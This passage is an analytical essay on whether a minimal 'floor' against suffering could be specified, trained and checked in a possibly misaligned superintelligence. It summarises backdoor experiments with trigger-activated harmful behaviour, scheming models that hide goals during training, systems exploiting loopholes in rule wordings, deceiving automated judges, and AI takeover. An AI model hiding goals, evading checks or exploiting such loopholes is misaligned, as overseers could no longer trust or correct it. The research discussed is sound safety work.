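The table applies each wording literally and assumes that the list includes the Nuremberg Code and a duty to protect people from one another.

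| Case | Cap on pain | Consent on reflection | List of forbidden treatments | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedated vault | Allows it | Forbids it, unless people would agree | Unclear | Allows it, since sleepers never ask to leave |
| Comfortable enclosure | Allows it | Forbids it for anyone who would refuse | Probably allows it | Forbids it, unless death is the only exit on offer |
| Covert experiments | Allows painless ones | Forbids them, unless subjects would agree | Forbids them | Allows them, since subjects don't know |
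| People edited to be content | Allows it | Depends on whether the original or edited person decides | Unclear | Allows it, since nobody wants to leave |
| People tormenting one another | Forbids severe torment | Forbids it, if the victim's refusal overrides the tormentor's | Forbids severe torment | Helps victims who are able to leave |
| Childbirth or a marathon | Forbids it if the pain exceeds the cap | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

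The consent rule does best on these cases. The cap on pain and the right to leave protect only people who feel that something is wrong, so a system can satisfy both rules by removing that feeling.

### What happens when the floor and survival conflict

Even a perfect definition of the floor wouldn't settle what a system should do when it can't keep everyone both alive and above the floor. Suppose 1,000 people live in a damaged shelter. The system can keep all of them alive, but 10 will be in torment, far below the floor. It can let 100 die painlessly and keep the other 900 in good health. Or it can let everyone die painlessly.

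With strict priority for the floor, the system first makes the number of people in torment as small as possible, and considers survival only to break ties. With strict priority for survival, it does the reverse. A weighted sum instead sets an exchange rate. If L is the number of people alive, T the number in torment and m the weight on each case of torment, the system maximises

L − mT

Keeping everyone alive scores 1,000 − 10m, keeping 900 scores 900, and letting everyone die scores zero.

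| Rule | All three options available | Choice only between all living and all dying |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for the floor | Keeps 900 | Everyone dies |
| Strict priority for survival | Keeps all 1,000 | Keeps all 1,000 |
| Weighted sum, m = 5 | Keeps all 1,000 | Keeps all 1,000 |
| Weighted sum, m = 50 | Keeps 900 | Keeps all 1,000 |
| Weighted sum, m = 200 | Keeps 900 | Everyone dies |

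Under strict priority for the floor, the system acts like Smart's ruler. In the right-hand column, it kills 1,000 people to spare 10 from torment, and it would do the same to spare one. Strict priority for survival is just as extreme, because it would keep 999 people in torment to prevent one painless death. The weighted sum avoids both extremes, but it allows torture when that saves enough lives. At m = 5, for example, the system would torture one person to save six.

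Uncertainty makes strict priority even harder to apply. Only a world without people carries no risk that somebody ends up in torment, so a system that puts the floor first and counts every tiny risk will always choose extinction.

Barrington proposes a way for absolute rules to allow small risks. The system calculates the expected amount of wrongdoing in each option and rounds it. Options that round to the same figure are then compared by their ordinary harms and benefits. Suppose the system rounds to the nearest whole victim. A one-in-a-million chance of tormenting one person gives 0.000001 expected victims, which rounds to zero, while the same chance of tormenting a billion people gives 1,000. A system that ignored one-in-a-million chances would treat the two alike.

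A system could still get round this by splitting a serious risk into many small ones that each round to zero. Barrington suggests using finer rounding as the risks add up.

Rounding wouldn't solve the problem for a large population, though. If one person in a million will fall below the floor whatever the system does, then 8,000 out of eight billion will, and extinction still looks better. The solution seems to be to apply the absolute rules to what the system does instead of to the state of the world, as Barrington's constraints do. A system that may neither kill people nor torment them can't end their suffering by killing them. It can then try to reduce suffering it didn't cause, and weigh that aim against others.

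Bans on actions can still conflict. If the system already runs the shelter, withdrawing its help may kill people and continuing may keep them in pain. But these conflicts are much rarer than cases in which someone somewhere is suffering.

International law similarly combines an absolute ban with a flexible threshold. States may not torture anyone for any reason, but judges have considerable freedom to decide what is severe enough to count as torture.

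### A combined wording

The essay *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes a "minimal benevolence" towards humans that combines survival with several of these ideas. It includes preventing death, extinction and unbearable suffering. Humans may do whatever they like if it doesn't conflict with those aims, and the AI may not rewrite their minds against their will. Under this proposal, most people now alive should agree that the result is not hell.

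Relying on the judgment of people now alive is a sensible defence against editing, because a system can't pass the test by creating contented successors. But Turchin puts preventing death before freedom, so the AI could still be overprotective. He offers his conditions as hints rather than a legal code, and thinks an exact definition of benevolence might be more dangerous than none. He asks the AI not to cheat by exploiting the wording, which is little help to a designer who expects it to do so.

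A stricter version could combine the parts of the four wordings that worked:

- The system may not kill anyone now alive or born later, or pressure anyone to die.
- It may not confine people, sedate them, experiment on them or alter their minds without their informed consent, which they must give beforehand and can withdraw.
- It may not inflict severe pain or distress on anyone who hasn't accepted it, and must protect people from others who would.
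- Anyone may leave for a place where the same rules apply.

These rules forbid the sedated vault, the enclosure and the covert experiments. They also forbid the system from editing people who already exist and require it to stop torment, but they allow childbirth and marathons. The bans on the system's own actions would take strict priority, while the duty to protect people would need a weight, because the system can't protect everybody from everything.

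Several terms still need definitions. "Severe" needs a threshold and someone other than the system to apply it. "Informed consent" needs a limit on persuasion, since a superintelligence might talk people into almost anything without lying. Emergency patients and small children need someone to decide for them. The wording must also specify whether "anyone" includes uploads and simulated people. The right to leave needs exceptions for murderers and people with dangerous infections, which a dishonest system could stretch to cover everybody.

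A system could also produce an edited population by designing children to be content with a vault, and there would be no earlier person whose consent it should have sought. Banning all influence over children would rule out schools and medicine, so whoever writes the rules would have to decide which traits a system may give a child.

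## Whether a floor is easier to specify and train than human welfare

People who say a floor against suffering would be easy to provide usually mean that an AI would need few resources to respect it. But designers would first have to specify the floor, wording it so that a system that satisfies the wording does what they meant. They would then have to train a system to follow it and check that the training had worked. These tasks could be too hard for anyone to complete, even if respecting the floor took a negligible share of the AI's resources.

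A floor against suffering could be hard to specify and train and still be a sensible fallback, as long as it is much easier than making an AI understand and care about human welfare as a whole. If it is nearly as hard, developers might as well attempt the whole task.

### The case for an easy floor

In 1945, Popper argued for reducing suffering rather than promoting happiness, partly because he thought ethical demands become clearer when people state them negatively. He compared this to science, which he thought progresses by eliminating false theories. A government can see that people are hungry without knowing what the best life for them would be.

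A floor leaves so much else undecided that it helps with specification. The negative wording makes no difference, since "nobody may starve" and "everybody must have enough to eat" demand the same thing. Popper also had in mind reformers who tackle one evil at a time and learn from their mistakes, but designers of a superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, made a similar case for AI. He argued that a truly good outcome requires several successes at once. The right people have to build the first dominant AI, know how to give it values, and have a satisfying description of those values. They may also have to get its decision-making method right and protect it from many failures that are hard to foresee. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier, because it means staying out of one set of futures instead of reaching a very specific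 one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of Gloor's four requirements has an independent 80% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

If a floor were so simple that nobody could describe it wrongly, the chance would rise only modestly, to 0.8³, or about 51%, because somebody still has to build the AI and get the floor into it. For the argument to work, floors must also be easier to get right at the other steps. Gloor thinks fail-safe measures are easier, because they require only enough control over an AI to predictably avoid the outcomes with the most suffering.

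But his claim, like DiGiovanni's, is about astronomical suffering, and a floor combined with a survival guarantee is a much smaller target.

One of his proposals resembles a floor. Designers would give an AI a simple, unambitious backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety tests. He thought it would be difficult to choose tests that people with different values could accept, and to make sure that the backup takes over exactly when it should. Like his paperclip protector, an AI with a modest backup goal would also have resources to spare for research that might involve suffering.

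### How far a wide margin helps

Designers who can't measure welfare accurately could set the threshold well above the level they care about. In the invented example with three prices, raising the floor from 0 to +2 takes another 90 units, which is negligible for a system that commands a billion. With the higher floor, people still live tolerably if the AI overrates everyone's welfare by a point or two.

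The difficulty is that the AI will be choosing among a great many options, and it will pick a bad one if that option is cheap and happens to pass. Suppose that every option it examines would leave people exactly at the level the designers want to avoid, and that it misjudges each one independently. An option passes if the error e is larger than the margin m. With n options, the number of bad ones that pass is on average

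n × P(e > m)

The table gives the margin at which this equals one, so a safe margin would have to be wider. In the middle column, errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, very large errors are more common, and the chance of an error above m is 1/m².

| Bad options examined | Margin if errors follow a bell curve | Margin if large errors are common |
|---|---|---|
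| 1,000 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 7.0 | 1 million |

If errors follow a bell curve, the floor needs a margin only a little more than twice as wide when an AI searches a billion times as many options. If very large errors are common, no realistic margin is enough.

The errors that worry people most seem to be large ones. If the system drugs people to raise their reported satisfaction, it can meet a higher threshold by increasing the dose. A margin may therefore protect well against ordinary inaccuracy but poorly against strong optimisation. Designers could reduce the danger by limiting the system to ways of life that people have already tried, since researchers can check their measures there. That would exclude drugged populations, but also some real improvements.

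### A floor in practice: farm animals

Governments already set minimum standards for creatures that have no power over their keepers. In 1965 a British committee under Francis Brambell said that a farm animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. The Farm Animal Welfare Council, which advised the British government, later developed this into the Five Freedoms:

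- freedom from hunger and thirst
- freedom from discomfort
- freedom from pain, injury and disease
- freedom to express normal behaviour
- freedom from fear and distress

The list is short, and most people would readily accept it. But no farmer can keep an animal free of all fear and pain, so the Council treated the freedoms as ideals rather than a minimum. In 2009 it proposed a floor, under which every farm animal should have "a life worth living" from the animal's own point of view. That standard is closer to what people care about, but checking whether a farm meets it is much harder.

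For farm animals, requirements for food, water and space are the easiest to specify and check. European Union law requires at least 750 square centimetres per hen in a cage, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Trained inspectors can also count dead, lame and injured animals, which is a better measure of the animals' welfare than cage size. Fear and boredom are harder to assess, and there is no accepted way to combine all of these into a judgement of whether a hen's life is worth living.

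Producers have also adapted the animals to the conditions. Crowded hens peck one another, so many farmers trim their beaks. Breeders developed chickens that grow so fast that their legs often fail, even on farms that follow the space rules. The philosopher Paul Thompson has written about hens that are blind from birth and seem to cope better with crowding. If they do suffer less, a standard based on distress would favour breeding more of them, which most people find repugnant. This is the same problem as the edited population, but it requires only ordinary breeding.

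The comparison is partly encouraging. The European Union has banned barren cages for laying hens since 2012, so a crude rule about equipment did remove one of the worst conditions. A floor for humans should also be easier to write in one respect, because people can say what is wrong. But farmers have limited ability to exploit loopholes, and outside inspectors can stop them, which may not be true of a powerful AI.

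### Pointing to what a language model already knows

Some researchers think the specification problem has largely gone away. Yudkowsky once wrote that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because a powerful system can satisfy any shorter request in a way its author never imagined. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a 2026 essay, agrees that an AI needs to understand at least one whole human morality. It argues that language models already do, having learned from tens of trillions of words and word fragments, mostly from books and the internet. A written goal then only needs to point to the right part of what the model has learned.

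Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by writing down the behaviour it wants in a document called a constitution, which the models use to produce and grade training examples. According to the essay, an early instruction to be as harmless and ethical as possible worked surprisingly well, though the current document is about 22,000 words long.

A floor could work the same way. "Never keep anyone in a life they would find unbearable" is a short sentence, but a model trained on thousands of memoirs of prison and illness contains detailed information about what it means. This may also weaken the result that briefly specified goals lead capable agents to catastrophe, since most of the information would be in the model rather than the sentence.

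If a few words can point to unbearable suffering, however, a few others can point to a good life. A floor would then be hardly easier to specify than human welfare, and designers would have less reason to settle for it. The remaining point in its favour is that, as Smart conceded, people agree more widely about evils, so it matters less exactly what the words refer to.

People do not completely agree even about misery. *Constitutional AI Alignment* warns that the knowledge a goal refers to contains contradictions, since a model learns from both fiction and fact, and from both religion and science. Much writing about suffering treats it as deserved punishment or as good for the soul. A capable system that noticed the conflict would have some freedom to decide which ideas the rule refers to.

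The essay also warns that a very capable system might ask whether its instructions follow from some underlying logic or are "just a laundry list", and if they are a list, how much of it is negotiable. A floor that designers add to an otherwise indifferent AI has no underlying logic that the AI would recognise. A system that cares about people, by contrast, has a reason to extend the floor to cases its designers forgot.

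Understanding the rule wouldn't make a system want to follow it, and the essay says that training the intended behaviour is the hard part. Soares made a related point in his 2023 exchange with Christiano. He said an AI could solve the philosophical problems of helping people correctly by human standards, but he doubted whether it would want to help them in that sense.

### The exchange between Soares and Christiano

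Christiano argued that an AI might well devote a tiny share of its resources to what weaker creatures want. Soares replied that this "pseudokindness" is underdefined, and that many versions of it would ruin the people it was supposed to benefit. In one example, from a list he wrote with Yudkowsky, an AI grants wishes that careless people use to ruin themselves. An AI might also serve the preferences people state, the ones their behaviour reveals, the badly considered ones they hold before they have thought much about philosophy, or the ones they would hold on reflection. Soares also asked whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let it grow up.

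Soares doubted that even humans are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the money could instead help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. If people met a young alien species, he guessed, they would teach it about friendship instead of fulfilling its wishes. People who want to treat weaker creatures well usually also want to influence what those creatures become, and an AI would have its own ideas about what humans should become.

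Christiano answered that a helper would try something else if it found that people hated its help. Some utilitarians might "help" people in ways most people would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. He expected most helpers to ask, hear that people didn't want to die, and leave them alive. He called it misleading to suggest that only a rare and precise form of caring could avoid results that bad.

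Soares said he was imagining people who don't object. Their preferences aren't very consistent, and they endorse each step but end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Nobody checks that outcome against what they would have wanted on reflection.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose that someone accepts any change that leaves 95% of what they currently care about intact. After 50 such changes, the share of their original concerns that survives is

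0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

The person never wanted to refuse any of the changes. A rule could instead compare each change with the starting point and stop at, say, 70%, which the person would reach after about seven changes. But a child who grows up normally also loses most of her early concerns, and few people would want a system to prevent that.

Christiano replied that the question was only whether the helper would produce something its beneficiaries considered as bad as death. He said that people who try to respect someone's preferences usually pay attention to autonomy and self-determination, and he didn't think they needed to work out anyone's ideal preferences to avoid killing everyone. Soares answered that giving creatures power before they have wisdom can easily wreck them. For example, many teenagers hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they could. Another participant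 suggested that a helper who fears ruining an alien species can leave it alone and give it no new powers.

By the end, Soares had moved slightly towards expecting that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He said the argument plausibly supported a probability of at least one in a thousand, and that he wasn't sure where he would end up. He suspected the remaining disagreement was about whether the human way of caring for others is simple and natural, or one peculiar version among many.

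The two men partly applied different standards. Christiano asked whether help would be as bad as death for the people who received it, while Soares asked whether those people would have endorsed the outcome on reflection. An AI could easily meet the lower standard and fail the higher one, so Christiano's reply is a better defence of a floor than of full alignment. But his reply depends on the helper asking people what they think and caring about the answer, and a system that obeys a fixed rule might do neither. Soares's concession is also a problem for anyone who favours a bare survival guarantee, because the more likely people are to survive without a guarantee, the more it matters how the AI would treat them.

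### Who the floor covers

The condition wᵢ ≥ w_min applies to every person i, so designers have to specify who counts as a person. This is mostly clear for people with ordinary bodies, but becomes unclear once software can run a human mind.

Suppose that uploads count, and that one uploaded person and all her copies each make a new copy every year. After 30 years there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, of her. If each copy is entitled to a decent life, respecting the floor no longer takes a negligible share of anyone's resources. The system would have a reason to restrict copying or to stop counting copies, and the floor wouldn't protect copies that don't count.

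Uploads might also run faster than brains. If an upload ran a thousand times faster and the system checked on everyone once a day, the upload could experience almost three years of suffering between checks. The same floor could therefore be adequate for people with bodies but fail for uploads.

The floor must also specify whether it covers future people. If it protects everyone who will ever live, the surest way to avoid violating it is to have fewer births. If it protects only people now alive, anyone born later has no protection. A designer could require the system to protect whoever is born and forbid it to influence how many are born. That seems right, but the rule would be hard to follow because almost everything a powerful system does to housing, work or medicine will influence how many children people have.

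These questions are just as hard for a floor as for a complete account of human welfare. A system with good values might work out sensible answers as new kinds of minds appeared, but someone who writes a floor as a fixed rule has to anticipate those minds.

### Training a model to misbehave less harmfully

Even a well-specified floor helps only if developers can instill it in a system that has gone wrong in other respects. Julian Stastny, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that tries to reduce s-risks, tested a small version of this idea. His February talk, *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025), began with the obvious objection that if developers can influence a misaligned model at all, they might as well align it completely.

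He gave several reasons why partial influence might be possible when full alignment isn't. A scheming model behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal, whatever that goal is. Training therefore does little to determine the goal's details, and developers might be able to change them. The parts of the model that pursue the hidden goal may also overlap with the parts that produce good behaviour, so training that changes one would change the other. Goals can be compatible, as when red paperclips satisfy both someone who wants paperclips and someone who wants red things. And lying about everything is risky if researchers are looking for lies, so a model might misrepresent only some of its goals.

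In an early experiment, Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a message contained a certain trigger. He then trained it to answer in lowercase, using only messages without the trigger. Sometimes this removed the hidden behaviour. In other cases the trigger still produced the meow reply, but often in lowercase. The disadvantage of this training was that the model now answered all users in lowercase.

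In the main experiment, he trained three open models, with 8, about 22 and 32 billion parameters, to give useful answers to dangerous requests when a trigger was present and to refuse when it wasn't. He then gave them safety training, again without the trigger. For dangerous requests, the models learned to prefer a refusal to any other answer, and a useless or misleading answer to a useful one. They also learned to keep helping with harmless requests. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

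| Safety training | What happened when the trigger returned |
|---|---|
| Refusals preferred to useful answers | Barely any change |
| Useless answers also preferred to useful ones | Far fewer seriously harmful answers, though some remained |

Another language model graded the answers for harmful usefulness, and those from before safety training scored about 7.5 out of 10. The new method also noticeably affected some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards without any trigger.

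Ryan Greenblatt suggested testing whether any unfamiliar alternative would disrupt the hidden behaviour, in which case a refusal in German might work as well as a useless answer. At first, the German refusals weakened the behaviour a lot. Stastny traced this to his use of one stock sentence for every English refusal, which led the model to assign German refusals a very low probability. Training on such improbable text tends to disrupt a model broadly. With more natural refusals, the effect shrank and the original method did better. The other methods mainly made the models refuse more often, while his mainly made their answers less useful.

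The models did about as well as before on two standard tests of knowledge and conversation. But they became somewhat less likely to refuse dangerous requests, because the training had sometimes rewarded a useless answer. Their answers to these requests were almost never useful, but Stastny thought a company should test thoroughly for backfiring before using the method. It would also be worth checking for a change in character, which the two tests wouldn't reveal, because training a model to mislead some users is a little like the narrow training that produced emergent misalignment.

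### How far this is from a floor

Stastny was unsure what to conclude. One colleague thought he had written an alignment paper, since he had made a misaligned model less harmful. Another reading is that backup plans can work and that researchers should look for other aspects of behaviour to change in the same way. Stastny said he planned no follow-up work himself, but he suggested testing whether training could make models less spiteful towards one another, which would be much closer to a floor against suffering.

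His best argument is encouraging for adding a floor against suffering. He hopes to change aspects of behaviour about which a misaligned model has only weak preferences. A system that only has to keep people alive has no preference about how they live, so their welfare might be one of these aspects. But he expects that repeatedly retraining the models to be harmful would eventually make them resist his method. Similarly, if treating people badly helped an AI with its tasks, further training on those tasks could remove the floor.

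The experiment is far from a superintelligence that has taken power. Stastny knew what the hidden misbehaviour was because he had put it there himself. He could show the models thousands of examples of better and worse answers, but nobody can collect that many examples of how to treat a conquered humanity well or badly. His models were small and answered one message at a time, and in earlier experiments with hidden triggers, the behaviour persisted most in the largest models. His models also became worse at causing harm without coming to care about anyone, so an AI trained this way might be bad at making weapons and still store people in a vault.

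*Training with Honeypots* (Pandey, Jin and colleagues, 2026) supports the narrower finding. Pandey and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that look harmful but are useless in practice. In their example, advice on sending hate mail tells the user to find invisible stamps, fold the letter into a paper aeroplane and post it to the wind. On one 8-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded slightly less often, and human raters found the remaining harmful-looking answers less usable and often nonsensical. They report that the approach worked on three models and that the models kept their performance on normal tasks.

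An AI can also fail less harmfully by breaking down. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained against probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. When the probes kept updating, harmful answers gave way to changes of subject, answers that only seemed to comply, and garbled text. In the selected versions, garbled text made up a large share of answers and explicit refusals at most 1%. Garbled text is fine when the alternative is a usable recipe for harm, but an AI that runs everyone's food supply shouldn't fail this way, because people depend on it continuing to work. Breaking down isn't inevitable, since answers stayed coherent in the same paper's tests of honesty.

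Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) tested three ways of training models to refuse harmful requests on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, didn't reduce general ability, and remained open to small corrections. No method achieved all three. A floor would need at least the first property and probably the third, in a system whose behaviour is much more complicated than refusing a request.

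### Checking that the floor holds

A floor is in one way easier to check than full human welfare, because a single person in torment is enough to show that it has failed, while no single observation could show whether humanity is flourishing. Popper saw this advantage in negative demands. But designers need to find the failure before it happens to real people.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

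3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, up to 0.03% of people might fall below the floor, which is 2.4 million people in a population of eight billion. To bring the limit down to one person, designers would need 24 billion clean tests. Even that assumes that the tests resemble the situation in which the floor has to hold.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* makes the same point about current systems: a practical set of tests is rarely large enough to contain the failures that matter. Researchers can extrapolate from the worst results they see, and the paper finds that one method of doing this usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake. But the method can predict too few if the tests miss a rare kind of situation in which the system often fails. An AI takeover is that kind of situation, since developers can't easily rehearse it.

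The tools for checking can also be wrong. Four automated judges rated the nonsense about invisible stamps as harmful, but a human reader did not. That mistake did no damage, but a judge that responds to how an answer looks could also approve an outcome in which people suffer, if it were presented well. Human readers may do better, though they can't read everything, and they would have to notice when a superintelligence was deceiving them. In the earlier experiments with hidden triggers, training on examples that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

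Farm inspectors can arrive without warning and have a farm closed if the animals are starving. Nobody could enforce a standard this way on an AI that already controlled the farms, the roads and the courts. Designers would have to test the AI before it gained that control, when it would still have something to gain by passing.
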